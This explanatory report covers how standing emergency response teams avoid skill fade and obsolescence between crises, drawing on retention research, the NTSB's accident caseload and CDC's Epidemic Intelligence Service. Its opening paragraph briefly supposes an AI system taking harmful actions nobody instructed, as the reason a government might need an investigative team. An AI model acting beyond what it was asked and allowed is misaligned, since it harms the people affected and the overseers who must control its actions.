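# Keeping standing response teams skilled and useful between emergencies

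## What a standing response team is, and why its skills fade

A standing response team is a group that an employer keeps on staff, permanently or for a fixed term, to respond to emergencies in one field. The United States employs investigators who travel to plane and train wrecks, and epidemiologists who trace disease outbreaks. Britain has a small public health team that can fly to an epidemic abroad. Mine operators maintain rescue teams, and many governments employ specialists who respond to break-ins on computer networks. A government would need a similar team to find out quickly why an artificial intelligence (AI) system had taken harmful actions that nobody told it to take.

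Ambulance crews get their practice from calls, but standing response teams get few calls. Each big one takes many people at once, so the employer has to either staff the team for its worst weeks or accept that it will be too small in them. For example, a hypothetical team of twelve might face two major emergencies a year, each occupying ten members for six weeks. Emergency work would take up 120 of the 624 person-weeks the employer pays for, a little under a fifth, and there would be no major emergency for forty weeks of the year. A stretch without a major emergency is a quiet period, and the regular work the team does whether or not there is an emergency is its steady workload.

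With too little steady work, a team's skills weaken, ambitious people leave, and whoever controls the budget sees salaries with nothing to show for them. Too much steady work also does harm. If people outside the team depend on everything it does, its leader must either let them down when an emergency comes or send too few responders. Responders who go straight from one crisis to the next also have no time to train or to write down what they learned. Some employers save money by keeping the permanent team small and relying on surge staff, outside people who join for the length of an emergency, but surge staff need practice too, and somebody has to arrange it.

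### Two ways to lose an ability

People can lose their usefulness during a quiet period in two ways. One is skill fade, the loss of a learned skill through lack of practice. Someone who learns to give chest compressions, for example, might press too shallowly after a year without giving any. The other is obsolescence, when the thing a skill applies to changes and the skill stops being useful even though the person still has it. A tester might spend six months learning how one AI model behaves, which requests bring out its faults and how to read its records. If the developer then replaces the model, much of that knowledge no longer applies.

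Practice restores a faded skill with fairly little effort. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) describes early psychologists who found this by experimenting on themselves. One taught himself to type over fifty days, stopped for a little over two years and then retrained for eleven days. Another tested himself after 25 years and again after 50, when he was past eighty. Their skills had declined, but they recovered them in less time than they had first needed. Practice doesn't fix obsolescence, because the earlier skill no longer fits the work. A tester who keeps drilling on a withdrawn model will stay skilled at a job that no longer exists. Obsolescence calls for fresh exposure, meaning work on the systems that people use now. Fresh exposure alone does little for fade, though. Somebody who reads about every new model but never runs an investigation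 will investigate badly despite knowing the field. The two failures look alike from the outside because a capable person performs badly in both cases, so a manager who mistakes obsolescence for fade will order more drills when the person needs fresh exposure.

### How fast unused skills fade

Almost all the experimental evidence is about how skills fade. Armies have long been interested in this because soldiers must stay ready for some tasks they may never perform for real, as noted in MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), an American review of retention research. The best-known attempt to measure the loss is *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998), which names disaster teams among the people at risk. It is a meta-analysis, meaning that it statistically pools the results of earlier experiments. The analysis covers 178 results from 8,719 people, after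 the removal of eleven outliers. In the typical experiment, researchers trained a group, tested it immediately, left it without practice for some time and tested it again.

The measure of loss, written *d*, is the average score on the second test minus the average on the first, divided by the standard deviation, which is the usual measure of how widely scores spread. A *d* of −1 means that the average person has sunk to a level below which only about 16% of the newly trained group scored. Arthur and colleagues sorted the results by length of non-use:

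| Time without use | Average loss (*d*) | Results pooled | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 day | 0.02 | 3 | 45 |
| 1–7 days | −1.01 | 89 | 3,325 |
| 8–14 days | −1.52 | 13 | 680 |
| 15–28 days | −0.93 | 19 | 766 |
| 29–90 days | −0.65 | 33 | 2,656 |
| 91–180 days | −1.39 | 7 | 302 |
| 181–365 days | −1.03 | 11 | 670 |
| Over 365 days | −1.27 | 3 | 275 |

Across all lengths the loss averaged −0.95. After more than a year, the average person stood at roughly the tenth percentile of the newly trained group. (The article's abstract rounds this last loss up to −1.4, and its discussion turns that into performance at "less than 92%" of the earlier level. That is a slip. A *d* of −1.4 means that about 92% of newly trained people would outscore the average person a year on.)

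The table is good evidence that skills fade, but a poor guide to how fast. People lost more in the second week than after a year, and less between one and three months than in the first week. No single skill would fade in this pattern, but the rows cover different tasks. Half of the results come from the first week, and the bottom row is based on three results.

The differences between tasks matter more to a response team. Skills faded more on cognitive tasks, which involve perceiving, deciding and solving problems (−1.15), than on physical ones (−0.75). The loss was also greater on tasks scored for accuracy (−1.00) than on those scored for speed (−0.32). Continuous tasks, such as steering or problem solving, lost more than fixed sequences such as a preflight check. Arthur and colleagues had expected the reverse, but most of their continuous tasks were also cognitive, which may explain the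 result.

Their largest contrast was between people retested in the same place with the same procedure, who lost 0.94 of a standard deviation, and people for whom something had changed, who lost 2.07. No emergency reproduces the training room, so the second figure would be alarming if it rested on more than four results and 98 people. With so little data, it only supports varying the drills.

A randomised trial is better evidence of how often people need to practise than pooled laboratory work is. *Optimal training frequency for acquisition and retention of high-quality CPR skills* (Anderson and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial of training in cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), the chest compressions and breaths that keep blood moving after the heart stops. The researchers randomly assigned people to practise every 1, 3, 6 or 12 months for a year. In each session, participants did two minutes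 of compressions on a manikin, with a coach and a display of their performance, and repeated this until they reached an "excellent" standard or had tried three times. That standard required at least 90% of compressions to be 50 to 60 millimetres deep, at 100 to 120 a minute, and to let the chest rise fully in between. The researchers tested participants at twelve months, and their analysis covered 167 people.

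| Practice every | Share who gave excellent CPR after a year |
|---|---|
| Month | 58% |
| 3 months | 26% |
| 6 months | 21% |
| 12 months | 15% |

Monthly practice worked better than every other schedule, by a margin that chance would not readily explain. It took little time, at most six minutes of compressions a session, or 72 minutes over a year. Because the monthly group also practised more in total, the design does not separate the benefit of short gaps from the benefit of extra repetitions. Even in that group, four people in ten missed the standard.

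### What later reviews confirm and correct

Tatel's doctoral thesis estimated how fast skills fade over months and years, which Arthur and colleagues could not settle. It covered only procedural skills with a physical component, such as typing or suturing, and drew on 1,352 results from 457 sources. Accuracy fell by about 0.08 of a standard deviation for each month without regular use, and speed by about 0.06. The journal version, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), reports that people lost half of what they had gained from training after about 6.5 months on tests of accuracy, about 13 months on tests of speed, and 11 months on tests that mixed the two.

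These figures suggest a gentler decline than the CPR trial, in which even a three-month gap was associated with far fewer excellent performances. The strict pass mark probably explains part of the difference, because a modest average decline can leave many people just below it.

Tatel also applied Arthur and colleagues' method to physical skills alone, using studies published up to 1998. Accuracy fell by only 0.13 standard deviations in the first week, compared with 1.01 in the older analysis. Beyond a year it fell by 2.51, although only seven results support that figure. He suspects that the older analysis showed such steep early losses partly because it included tasks like memorising nonsense syllables, which people forget within days. Physical skills therefore fade less over two weeks without an emergency than the 1998 analysis estimated, and perhaps more over a year.

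He also found that accuracy declined about 0.06 of a standard deviation a month more slowly where people had some chance to perform the skill during the gap, even if only in an earlier test. That is a large difference compared with the overall rate of 0.08, though he found no such benefit for speed. He thinks most studies understate fade. In 378 of his comparisons people did better after the gap, which he attributes partly to relearning during the test itself. If someone gets ten attempts and recovers by the fourth, their average score will not show how poor the first attempt was, and a rescuer makes that first attempt on a patient.

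Not every review finds that skills fade steadily. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a meta-analysis of 111 results from training relevant to workplaces, put the overall loss at only −0.38 and found no clear linear relationship between the loss and how long skills went unused. The rate of loss also varies widely between skills, so these studies do not support a single refresher interval for all of them. In *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*, beginners who had learned to stitch under a microscope still had about 76% of their gain in speed a year later and 68% of their reduction in errors, though the second figure is very uncertain (plausible range 25% to 92%). *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia*, a systematic review, reports that skill in emergency airway management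 and defibrillation declines four to six months after training, keyhole surgery after six to eight months, and the insertion of dialysis catheters only after a year.

### From drills to judgement

Accident investigators and outbreak officers mostly rely on judgement, not on a physical skill like chest compressions. They decide which evidence to secure first, weigh conflicting accounts, and notice when the obvious explanation leaves something out. Does this judgement fade in the same way?

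Investigative skill may fade faster, since Arthur and colleagues found the heaviest losses in cognitive tasks and in tasks that reward accuracy over speed, and investigation is both. But 88% of their results came from laboratory studies, and how fast people forget a list of nonsense syllables is very weak evidence of how fast an experienced crash investigator loses skill. On the other hand, investigative skill may fade more slowly because the work is real and complicated. Tatel found that people lost accuracy more slowly on real-world tasks than on laboratory ones, and that they generally retained complex tasks better than simple ones. He left out skills with no physical component, however, so his slower rates do not transfer directly either. Investigators may also go over old cases in their heads, which counts as practice, and Arthur and colleagues excluded any study that included such rehearsal.

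Experience also seems to affect how fast skills fade, but the Australian review notes that most studies use novices or recent graduates. *Competence retention in safety-critical professions* (2020), another systematic review, found that novices who did not practise lost their skill faster than novices who did, and faster than people with some experience. A team of veterans may therefore keep its skills longer than one that takes new recruits every year. The same review calls for more research on complex skills outside medicine, the kind most response teams need.

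In *Use it or lose it?*, Hayes (2014) looked at Australian incident management teams, the groups that direct the response to a large emergency. He found only limited research on skill fade in the emergency services, so he drew on research from the army and hospitals. Accreditation for level 3 roles in these teams typically lasts three to five years, subject to some exercises and refresher training. That looks long compared with the half-lives of six to thirteen months reported for physical skills, but nobody has established the figure for command. The evidence is thin, but a reasonable working assumption is that unpractised judgement declines over months, at an unknown rate.

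### Four ways to fill a quiet period

Employers give responders four main kinds of work between emergencies. In routine cases, the team investigates minor events, or near misses, which could have caused serious harm but did not, with the same methods it uses for major events. In longer studies, it examines a question across many events, such as why one type of failure keeps recurring. In drills, it rehearses an emergency. In placements, a team member spends weeks or months doing ordinary work at another organisation, such as a hospital or a company.

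An employer can judge any of these by asking whether the work uses the emergency skill, whether it is interruptible (people can drop it at once and resume it later without much loss), and whether it would be worth doing if no emergency ever came. The table gives a first estimate, reasoned from the nature of the work.

| Kind of work | Uses the emergency skill? | Interruptible? | Useful in itself? |
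|---|---|---|---|
| Routine cases | Yes, on a smaller scale | Partly: evidence perishes and people wait for answers | Yes |
| Longer studies | Some of it, mainly analysis | Yes, if the team keeps good notes | Yes, if somebody acts on the findings |
| Drills | Yes, as far as the scenario is realistic | Yes | Hardly |
| Work placed with others | Depends on the post | Only if the host agrees to sudden recall | Yes, chiefly to the host |

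Routine cases look like the strongest protection against skill fade, and they also protect against obsolescence, because they are real cases involving whatever equipment people currently use. But frequent practice does not guarantee skill. A randomised trial in Uganda, *Adding video-debriefing to Helping-Babies-Breathe training enhanced retention of neonatal resuscitation knowledge*, followed birth attendants for six months after they had learned to revive newborns. Those who resuscitated at least one baby a month retained less of their competence than those who did so less often, and those with more than five years' service also retained less. Perhaps everyday habits on the ward crowded out what the course had taught, or perhaps the busier attendants worked in harder conditions. The trial cannot settle this because it did not assign people to busy wards. Adding video debriefing to the standard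 training raised the combined score for knowledge and skill by about three points. A team that relies on routine cases to stay skilled should therefore have somebody review how its members handled them.

Longer studies carry a different risk, which is that practical skills can fade while people work on them. Tatel cites research in which surgical trainees returning from research posts, and the senior doctors supervising them, felt that the trainees' technical skills had slipped. These were impressions, not test scores, but they fit the rest of the evidence. Studying old accidents keeps an investigator's reasoning and knowledge in use, but it doesn't exercise the ability to take charge of a wreck site at night.

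Drills can fill that gap cheaply, as the CPR trial suggests, provided that they are frequent and include feedback. However, drill scenarios are based on past emergencies, so a team can become excellent at handling an outdated kind of disaster. It is also unclear how often most skills need to be drilled. *Simulation-based procedure training (SBPT) in rarely performed procedures*, a paper on designing medical courses, reports that some studies found skills intact after 14 months and others found them declining by six. Au (2019), in *Improving skills retention after advanced structured resuscitation training*, reviewed the randomised trials on resuscitation courses and found too few good ones to reach a firm conclusion on most methods of slowing the loss.

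Placements are the most direct remedy for outdated skills, since the host uses current systems every day. They are also the hardest to interrupt. A hospital that has built its rota around a borrowed epidemiologist will be reluctant to release her in the middle of winter, so both employers need to agree on recall terms before she starts.

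## The NTSB: routine accident investigations and safety research

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is the US agency that investigates air, rail, road, sea and pipeline accidents. Disasters like airliner crashes are rare, but the agency has hardly any quiet periods because Congress requires it to investigate every civil aviation accident in the United States. Nearly all of these are small, such as a private pilot wrecking a light aircraft on landing. In other kinds of transport, it chooses which accidents to investigate or takes only the serious ones. It determines a "probable cause" for each accident and may recommend changes to companies and regulators, but it cannot regulate or punish anyone.

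The law gives the NTSB the routine cases that most standing response teams would have to seek out. These cases should keep investigators' skills from fading, but they keep coming even when investigators have no time for them.

### Three new cases a day

According to the NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), the aviation office opened 1,185 investigations of accidents and incidents in the United States in fiscal 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025), or more than three a day. Texas had 107 and Alaska 91. The office also received notice of 1,086 events abroad and assigned an official representative to 455 of them, because an international agreement gives the United States a part in foreign investigations that involve American aircraft or airlines.

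In the same year the office issued 1,182 reports that only determined a cause. Six others identified wider safety problems and led to 44 recommendations. However, the budget request summarises seven reports with new recommendations, and the 44 is the total for all seven. By either count, more than 99% of the office's reports on American accidents were routine.

NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy told a House committee in 2025 that the agency had 427 employees and almost 1,250 active investigations, according to Ewing, in *No DOGE Cuts at NTSB, Chair Says*. That is about 2.9 open cases per employee, but investigators carry more because many employees never investigate anything. These include lawyers, accountants, and judges who hear pilots' appeals against the loss of their licences. In fiscal 2025 the agency had 421 full-time equivalents, a measure that counts two half-time employees as one, and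 only 218 of these belonged to the four offices that run investigations. That is 5.7 open cases each, and the load per investigator is higher still because those offices also employ writers and administrators.

The NTSB's staff had shrunk to 416 by 30 September 2025. The agency plans for more than 1,300 new domestic cases and about 450 foreign ones a year across all kinds of transport, or a little over four per employee. The aviation office had 118 full-time equivalents in fiscal 2025, which works out to ten new domestic cases and almost four foreign ones each.

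No investigator could examine ten accidents a year as thoroughly as the NTSB examines an airliner crash, so the agency sorts every event into one of four classes, which determine the depth of the investigation and the type of report. Because many accidents have similar causes, the agency sees little safety benefit in examining each one in detail. With 1,250 open cases and 1,300 new ones a year, the average case stays open for roughly eleven or twelve months, if cases close about as fast as they open.

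### From a small crash to a probable cause

An ordinary case begins when the pilot or operator notifies the agency, which has a 24-hour operations centre. Managers decide how deep the investigation should go. A regional investigator then often handles the case alone, gathering the details and working with representatives of the organisations involved. Specialists help where the evidence calls for them. The investigator determines the probable cause and considers whether anything could prevent a repeat. The options range from an informal fix agreed on the spot to a published safety alert or a formal recommendation. For a case of limited scope, the head of the aviation office can issue the final report without taking it to the five-member Board that governs the agency.

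One small-aircraft crash, more serious than most, shows what an investigation can involve. On 24 February 2023 a Pilatus PC-12 air ambulance crashed near Stagecoach, Nevada, killing the pilot, a paramedic, a nurse and two passengers. Investigators considered whether the pilot had become disoriented in darkness and cloud, how the autopilot had behaved, how the operator judged risk before a flight, the weather, and the experience of the pilot and crew. Engineers extracted data from cockpit displays and personal electronic devices. They worked out the engine's speed during the descent from the sound on a surveillance camera's recording. They also compared the aircraft's onboard data with figures derived from its broadcast position signals, and found errors in the onboard data. Medical staff reviewed the pilot's health and toxicology.

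The agency reported on 4 June 2025, just over 27 months after the crash. It concluded that the pilot became disoriented and lost control, and that the aircraft then broke up in the air. Investigators could not determine why the autopilot had disengaged. The operator had assessed the flight's risks poorly and supervised too little. The agency made no recommendations.

Investigators do much of the same work in a major investigation. In January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. The agency's laboratory examined the plug and its fittings, and its recorder specialists analysed the flight data and found that the cockpit voice recording had been overwritten. The investigators had to establish why four bolts were missing, and traced the failure to how Boeing trained and supervised the factory workers who removed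 and replaced parts. Their methods were similar to those in the Stagecoach case, where investigators also examined the company after the aircraft.

Major and small cases differ mostly in leadership and scale. In a major aviation case, an investigator-in-charge directs several groups, each led by a chairman with a specialty such as engines, air traffic control or human performance. The table shows which parts of that work a regional investigator practises on small cases, judging from the agency's descriptions of both.

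| Task | Small case | Major case |
|---|---|---|
| Decide what evidence to secure and examine | Yes | Yes |
| Work with manufacturers and operators who have an interest in the result | Yes | Yes, with more of them |
| Write up the facts and determine a cause | Yes | Yes |
| Direct several specialist groups at once | Rarely | Yes |
| Present a report to the Board | Rarely | Yes |
| Take sworn testimony at a public hearing | No | Sometimes |
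| Handle intense press and congressional interest | Rarely | Yes |

A regional investigator who closes ten small cases a year therefore gets plenty of practice in reasoning from evidence but very little in leading. The agency partly makes up for this by having regional investigators support major investigations, where they can watch others lead. Specialists in Washington get similar experience from foreign accidents, where they work on a real disaster without having to manage it. Staff travelled to India after the Air India crash of June 2025 and to South Korea after the Jeju Air crash of December 2024, and in both cases another country's agency ran the investigation. Public hearings are too rare for most staff to learn from repetition, and the aviation office held one in fiscal 2025.

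Routine work also lets the agency try out its equipment. In late 2024 it introduced software for tracking evidence from accident scenes. The software's first major use came a few weeks later, after the midair collision near Washington's Reagan National Airport in January 2025, as Homendy recounts in the NTSB's *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025*.

### The laboratories and the researchers

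The NTSB's *Office of Research and Engineering* describes the agency's technical arm, which had 45 full-time equivalents in fiscal 2025. The office has four divisions and a medical programme. The materials laboratory examines wreckage to find out whether and how a part failed. The vehicle recorder division extracts data from recorders on aircraft, trains and ships, and from phones and computers. The vehicle performance division reconstructs how a vehicle moved, using video, laser scans and calculation. The safety research division looks for patterns across many accidents and also studies investigation methods.

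The first three divisions and the doctors serve every kind of investigation, so their skills depend least on recent disasters. In fiscal 2025 the materials laboratory examined parts from 141 accidents, and the recorder laboratories processed 529 devices, about ten a week. The performance staff produced 61 studies and animations, and the medical officers produced more than 226 reports. Recovering data from a damaged tablet in a private plane gives an engineer practice and keeps the engineer up to date with current electronics.

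Safety research is the part of the NTSB's work most like the longer studies other teams do in quiet periods. Topics come from accident data, changes in technology and individual investigations. Regional investigators may flag an accident that raises a wider issue, which the agency can take up in a public forum, at a Board meeting or in a safety research report.

Some NTSB accident investigations lead to wider studies. In June 2023 a trainee conductor for the railway company CSX was killed in Baltimore when he fell from the railcar he was riding as a train pushed cars through a terminal. To find out how common such accidents were, the research division studied injuries and deaths among employees riding on the side of railcars between 2010 and 2024. The investigation ended in June 2025 with five new recommendations. After a lorry drove into stationary traffic on an Ohio motorway, the division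 studied national data on fatal road crashes to describe what collisions at the end of a traffic queue have in common. That investigation produced eight new recommendations.

Studies like these are short and have a ready use, because investigators are waiting for the answer. They also tie research to accidents that have already killed somebody. Larger, free-standing safety research reports are much rarer, and the NTSB lists none completed in fiscal 2025. That year the research division published its annual statistical review of civil aviation accidents and continued a five-year update of its 2020 report on drug use in aviation. It also answered 216 requests for data and statistics from other parts of the agency, Congress and the public, roughly four a week. A researcher who has to answer requests at that rate will find it hard to spend six uninterrupted months on one question, though the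 agency doesn't report how the division spends its time.

The agency can also use old routine cases for research without writing a separate report. In September 2025 it reviewed completed investigations of landing-gear failures in two models of Cessna 210, a light aircraft, and found that a hydraulic part could develop fatigue cracks. The part had no adequate inspection criteria and no limit on its service life. The agency issued two recommendations, to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, and to the manufacturer. Earlier that year it had published a safety alert after analysing accidents in a family of light aircraft built by Van's. Several pilots had exceeded the maximum safe speed, which set off a violent vibration that tore the aircraft apart. No single crash would have shown either pattern so clearly, but the agency could compare cases because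 it had been obliged to investigate each one.

### How the backlog grew and shrank

Cases pile up when an agency has to accept them and has too few people to finish them. In February 2022 the NTSB had 442 investigations that had been open for more than two years. That is about a year's caseload for 44 members of the aviation office, at ten domestic cases each.

The NTSB's yearly funding rose from $110.4 million in fiscal 2018 to $129.3 million in 2023. Its *Fiscal Year 2025 Budget Request* (2024) says the increases went mainly on pay rises and higher pension and health insurance contributions, and did not allow staffing to grow. That last claim is hard to reconcile with the agency's own hiring. It had requested enough money for 425 full-time posts in fiscal 2023, and in September 2023 it expected to end the year with 433 employees, compared with a previous high of 397 in 2019.

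Trains' *NTSB increases staffing, cuts time to complete investigations* (2023) gives the agency's account of the recovery. The NTSB hired 57 people in one year and was on course to hire 70 in the next. The number of rail, pipeline and hazardous materials investigators rose by nearly half, and the air traffic control division was fully staffed for the first time in seven years. Over the same period, the number of cases more than two years old fell from 442 and was projected to reach zero by the end of September 2023.

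The timing supports the agency's claim that hiring cleared the backlog, but it doesn't prove it. New investigators need time to learn the work, so people hired in the summer of 2023 can't have closed many old cases by September. An agency under pressure can also close cases faster by investigating each one less deeply, and counts of hires and closures wouldn't show this. Still, better scheduling alone did not clear 442 old cases; the agency must also have used more people, done less work on each case, or both.

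### The Washington collision and everything else

On the evening of 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and a regional airliner collided over the Potomac River near Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The NTSB issued two urgent recommendations to the FAA 37 days later. That summer it held a three-day hearing at which witnesses testified under oath. Homendy also appeared before Congress about the accident.

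Other accidents soon followed the collision. The agency's list of significant aviation investigations still open at the end of September 2025 includes eight that began between 29 January and 12 April of that year. One concerned a near miss on a runway in Chicago, and the other seven concerned accidents that killed 100 people in total. The agency also sent staff to Toronto in February, after an American regional jet overturned on landing. Meanwhile, its workforce fell from a high of 445 in fiscal 2024 to 412 by 1 June 2025, according to the NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2026 Budget Request* (2025), as staff retired or left during a federal hiring freeze. The administration exempted public safety posts from the freeze, and the number had recovered slightly by September.

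The two budget requests allow a comparison of the agency's output in the year of the collision with the year before:

| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation reports that only determine a cause | 1,839 | 1,182 |
| Aviation reports leading to recommendations | 7 | 6 |
| New aviation recommendations | 35 | 44 |
| New recommendations, all kinds of transport | 141 | 127 |
| Major accidents attended by the agency's photo and video staff | 9 | 8 |

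Routine aviation reports fell by 36%, while the number of reports with recommendations hardly changed. A big accident that took investigators away from small cases would produce this pattern, but the figures can't separate that effect from other possible causes. Fiscal 2024 was probably an exceptional year, in which the agency closed several hundred more cases than it opened and so had fewer left to close in 2025. The loss of staff would have cut output with or without the collision. By the agency's own count, it attended no more major accidents than in the year before, when it dealt with both the door plug and the collapse of the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore.

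The small cases don't seem to have piled up again straight away. The aviation office opened 1,185 domestic cases in fiscal 2025 and issued 1,188 reports, so it roughly kept pace. The NTSB also reports that it beat its target for the average age of open investigations and met its target for the number more than two years old. It doesn't publish the targets or the actual figures there, so readers can't tell whether the targets were demanding.

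The number of late cases did not stay at zero after 2023. The Stagecoach report took more than two years, as did the report on the November 2022 collision between two historic aircraft at a Dallas air show. A hard landing in Georgia in September 2023 was still under investigation two years later. These are a few late cases among more than a thousand, far fewer than the 442. But the door plug investigation, which began ten months after the Stagecoach crash, took under 18 months, compared with 27 for Stagecoach. Two cases prove little, and the missing bolts may have been easier to investigate, but the NTSB would naturally assign staff first to an accident that Congress and the airlines were watching.

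Routine cases can be interrupted. An investigator can put a light-aircraft case aside once the evidence is safe, and a report that comes three months late usually puts nobody else in danger. The delay does affect the families and the pilots who might have learned something from the report. An agency that keeps putting such cases aside without enough people to return to them will end up with another backlog like the earlier one of 442 cases.

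### What the caseload crowds out

Outside reviewers have long worried about how the investigation workload affects the NTSB's other work. Around 2000, RAND, a research institute, found that the agency's investigators were overloaded and their training neglected. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has since pressed the agency about its training and the small number of safety studies it produced.

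The GAO's August 2023 audit of the NTSB's management made five recommendations. The agency considers three of them addressed, according to its *DRAFT Fiscal Years 2026–2030 Strategic Plan* (2026). The GAO had found that the goals in the previous plan gave the agency no way to measure what its investigations did for safety. That plan also didn't set out the staff or money needed to reach the goals, or a schedule for evaluating the agency's programmes. The new draft promises to continue evaluations "despite resource constraints". Evaluation has the same weakness here as training and research, because nobody outside the agency is waiting for it by a certain date.

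The measures that the NTSB published for fiscal 2025 don't show whether investigators are getting better or worse at investigating. They cover the age of cases, customer satisfaction, the return to office work and safety checks for staff at accident scenes. One covers training in emerging technology, but the agency records only that it was met. The Ugandan resuscitation trial suggests that a high caseload is weak evidence of skill unless somebody reviews the work. A supervisor or the Board must approve each NTSB report, but a report can look sound even if the investigator missed something at the scene.

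The NTSB can also lose experience through retirement, even when people's skills have not faded. It says that about a quarter of its employees could retire within a year and about 40% within five, because people tend to stay for a long time. If a quarter of its 416 employees left, the agency would lose about 104 people, more than it hired in either of the two years of fast recruitment before September 2023. The people best able to train the replacements would be the ones leaving. That is a reason to protect training time even in years when the caseload seems to leave none. In its new draft plan, the agency aims to be preparing successors for its critical posts by the end of 2028.

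Routine cases also keep investigators' skills only partly up to date. Investigating another Cessna with a cracked landing-gear part teaches them little about an air taxi that flies itself. The aviation office therefore has a division that develops methods for investigating accidents with drones, commercial spacecraft and new kinds of aircraft before many such accidents have happened.

Unlike the aviation office, the highway office can choose which accidents to investigate, because the country has far too many road crashes for its 33 full-time equivalent staff to cover them all. It picks crashes that involve automated vehicles or alternative fuels as well as those that kill many people. It sends teams of six, supported by two reconstruction experts, so its investigators also practise working as a group. However, it sees few ordinary crashes at first hand and has to rely on national statistics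 to learn whether its chosen cases are typical. Neither office's approach is a complete answer. A team could take a fixed number of ordinary cases for practice and choose the rest for what they could teach, which would expose it to new problems. It could reduce either kind of work when a disaster came.

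## Epidemic Intelligence Service officers: surveillance, analysis and a two-year term

The NTSB can keep an investigator for a whole career, but many of the investigators sent out by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US federal public health agency, leave after two years. They belong to the Epidemic Intelligence Service (EIS), a fellowship that trains health professionals as field epidemiologists, who go to outbreaks to find out what is making people ill and how to stop it. The epidemiologist Alexander Langmuir set up the EIS in 1951 with a class of 22 physicians and a sanitary engineer. The class that started in July 2025 had 47 members, including 15 physicians, 23 scientists with doctorates and five vets, according to CDC's *Epidemic Intelligence Service 2025 Annual Update* (2026).

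Between deployments, an EIS officer does an ordinary public health job. Each officer works for one CDC programme or one health department for the full two years, and leaves it only to deploy.

### An ordinary post, with leave to deploy

Officers spend about 10% of the fellowship in formal teaching and about 90% in supervised work, according to CDC's *What Fellows Do*, updated in August 2026. A decade earlier, *Epidemic Assistance by the Epidemic Intelligence Service* (Coronado, Chen and colleagues, 2016) put the split at roughly 5% to 95%. New officers take a month-long course in July on investigating outbreaks, analysing data and working with health departments. In October they spend a week on writing, presenting and dealing with reporters, and the following August a week on leadership and scientific writing. Those six weeks are about 6% of the two years, and a yearly conference and monthly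 training sessions make up the rest of the formal teaching.

In July 2025, 53 of the 95 officers worked at CDC itself. Another 27 worked in state or territorial health departments, 14 with cities, counties, tribes and other partners, and one in a joint post. The share working outside federal agencies is growing. CDC's *Frequently Asked Questions*, archived in 2020, reported that about 30% of officers worked outside CDC and other federal bodies, but 26 of the 47 officers in the class of 2025 went to health departments or other local partners. An officer in a state office sees local outbreaks first-hand but has fewer CDC specialists nearby.

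Local posts can lead to very large investigations. An officer already posted to Wisconsin's health department led the work showing that the parasite Cryptosporidium had spread through Milwaukee's water supply and made more than 400,000 residents ill.

Officers leave their posts mainly for epidemic-assistance investigations, or Epi-Aids. According to CDC's *Requesting EIS Services*, a state, tribal or foreign health authority, or another eligible body, first contacts a CDC specialist or the EIS office. They discuss whether CDC can help, and the authority then sends a written invitation. The team works for one to three weeks, usually on site. The requesting authority leads the investigation and generally keeps the data, while CDC's specialists supervise the team.

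Every Epi-Aid team must include at least one officer from outside the jurisdiction that asked for help, so each Epi-Aid takes an officer away from a host. Hosts accept officers knowing that they are trainees who may deploy at short notice, and most absences are short.

### What every officer has to complete

CDC requires each officer to complete a list of tasks called Core Activities of Learning. The current list has nine tasks, and an earlier one had eleven. The right-hand column below is a judgement about how each task would help in an outbreak.

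| Required activity | What it practises for an outbreak |
|---|---|
| Take part in a field investigation | The whole job: finding cases, interviewing people, collecting samples, working with local staff |
| Design, carry out and interpret an epidemiological analysis | Working out which exposure separates the ill from the well |
| Evaluate a surveillance system | Knowing how far to trust the case counts |
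| Give a public health talk | Explaining findings to colleagues who must act on them |
| Present to a scientific audience | Defending a conclusion against expert questions |
| Write a paper for a scientific journal | Setting out evidence fully enough for others to check |
| Write a short public health update | Reporting quickly from incomplete evidence |
| Write an abstract | Reducing a complicated investigation to its main result |
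| Explain a complex scientific idea to lay people | Telling the public what to do and why |

Six of the nine concern communication. Officers need these skills because an outbreak investigator usually has no power to close a factory or empty a shop's shelves, and has to convince somebody who does. For example, officers traced a rare infection called melioidosis to an aromatherapy oil sold in shops, and their evidence led to a recall.

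Only the field investigation requires an outbreak, and a small local one is enough. Officers can do the other eight activities in a quiet period, and can pause most of them if called away. The list therefore gives officers steady work regardless of which epidemics occur during their two years. It is less reliable as a guarantee of skill, because an officer could meet the field investigation requirement by assisting in a single investigation that somebody else led.

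### Evaluating a surveillance system

Public health surveillance is the regular collection of health data to spot trouble. In a typical system, doctors and laboratories report certain diseases to a health department, whose staff count them and watch for a rise. An officer who evaluates such a system learns how the numbers come about, and therefore how they mislead. CDC's guidelines for these evaluations, which it updated in 2001, list nine attributes to examine:

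| Attribute | What the evaluator asks |
|---|---|
| Simplicity | How many people and steps does each report pass through? |
| Flexibility | Could the system take on a new disease quickly? |
| Data quality | Are the records complete and correct? |
| Acceptability | Do doctors and laboratories actually take part? |
| Sensitivity | What share of the real cases does the system catch? |
| Predictive value positive | What share of the reported cases are real? |
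| Representativeness | Do reported cases resemble all cases in age, place and so on? |
| Timeliness | How long does each step take, from illness to action? |
| Stability | How often does the system break down? |

Suppose a county health department receives 75 reports of a bacterial gut infection in a year, and laboratory tests confirm 60 of them. The predictive value positive is 60 out of 75, or 80%.

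Sensitivity is harder to measure, because nobody has a list of every real case. The officer needs a second source, such as hospital records. If those records show 50 confirmed cases, and 30 of these are also among the department's 60, the department caught 60% of the hospital cases. If it caught the same share of all cases, the county had about 60 ÷ 0.6 = 100, and the department missed 40. Epidemiologists call this method capture-recapture. It assumes that being on one list doesn't change a patient's chance of being on the other. Hospitals often send reports to the health department, so the overlap may be too large, in which case the true sensitivity is below 60%.

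Next the officer might find that half of the 60 confirmed cases took 14 days or longer to go from first symptoms to a report. Dividing the delay into steps shows where to act. If patients wait four days to see a doctor, the laboratory takes eight and the paperwork takes two, a faster reporting form can save two days at most. Improving one attribute can also worsen another. If the department asks doctors to report every case of severe diarrhoea, it will catch more real cases, but its staff will spend more time on false ones.

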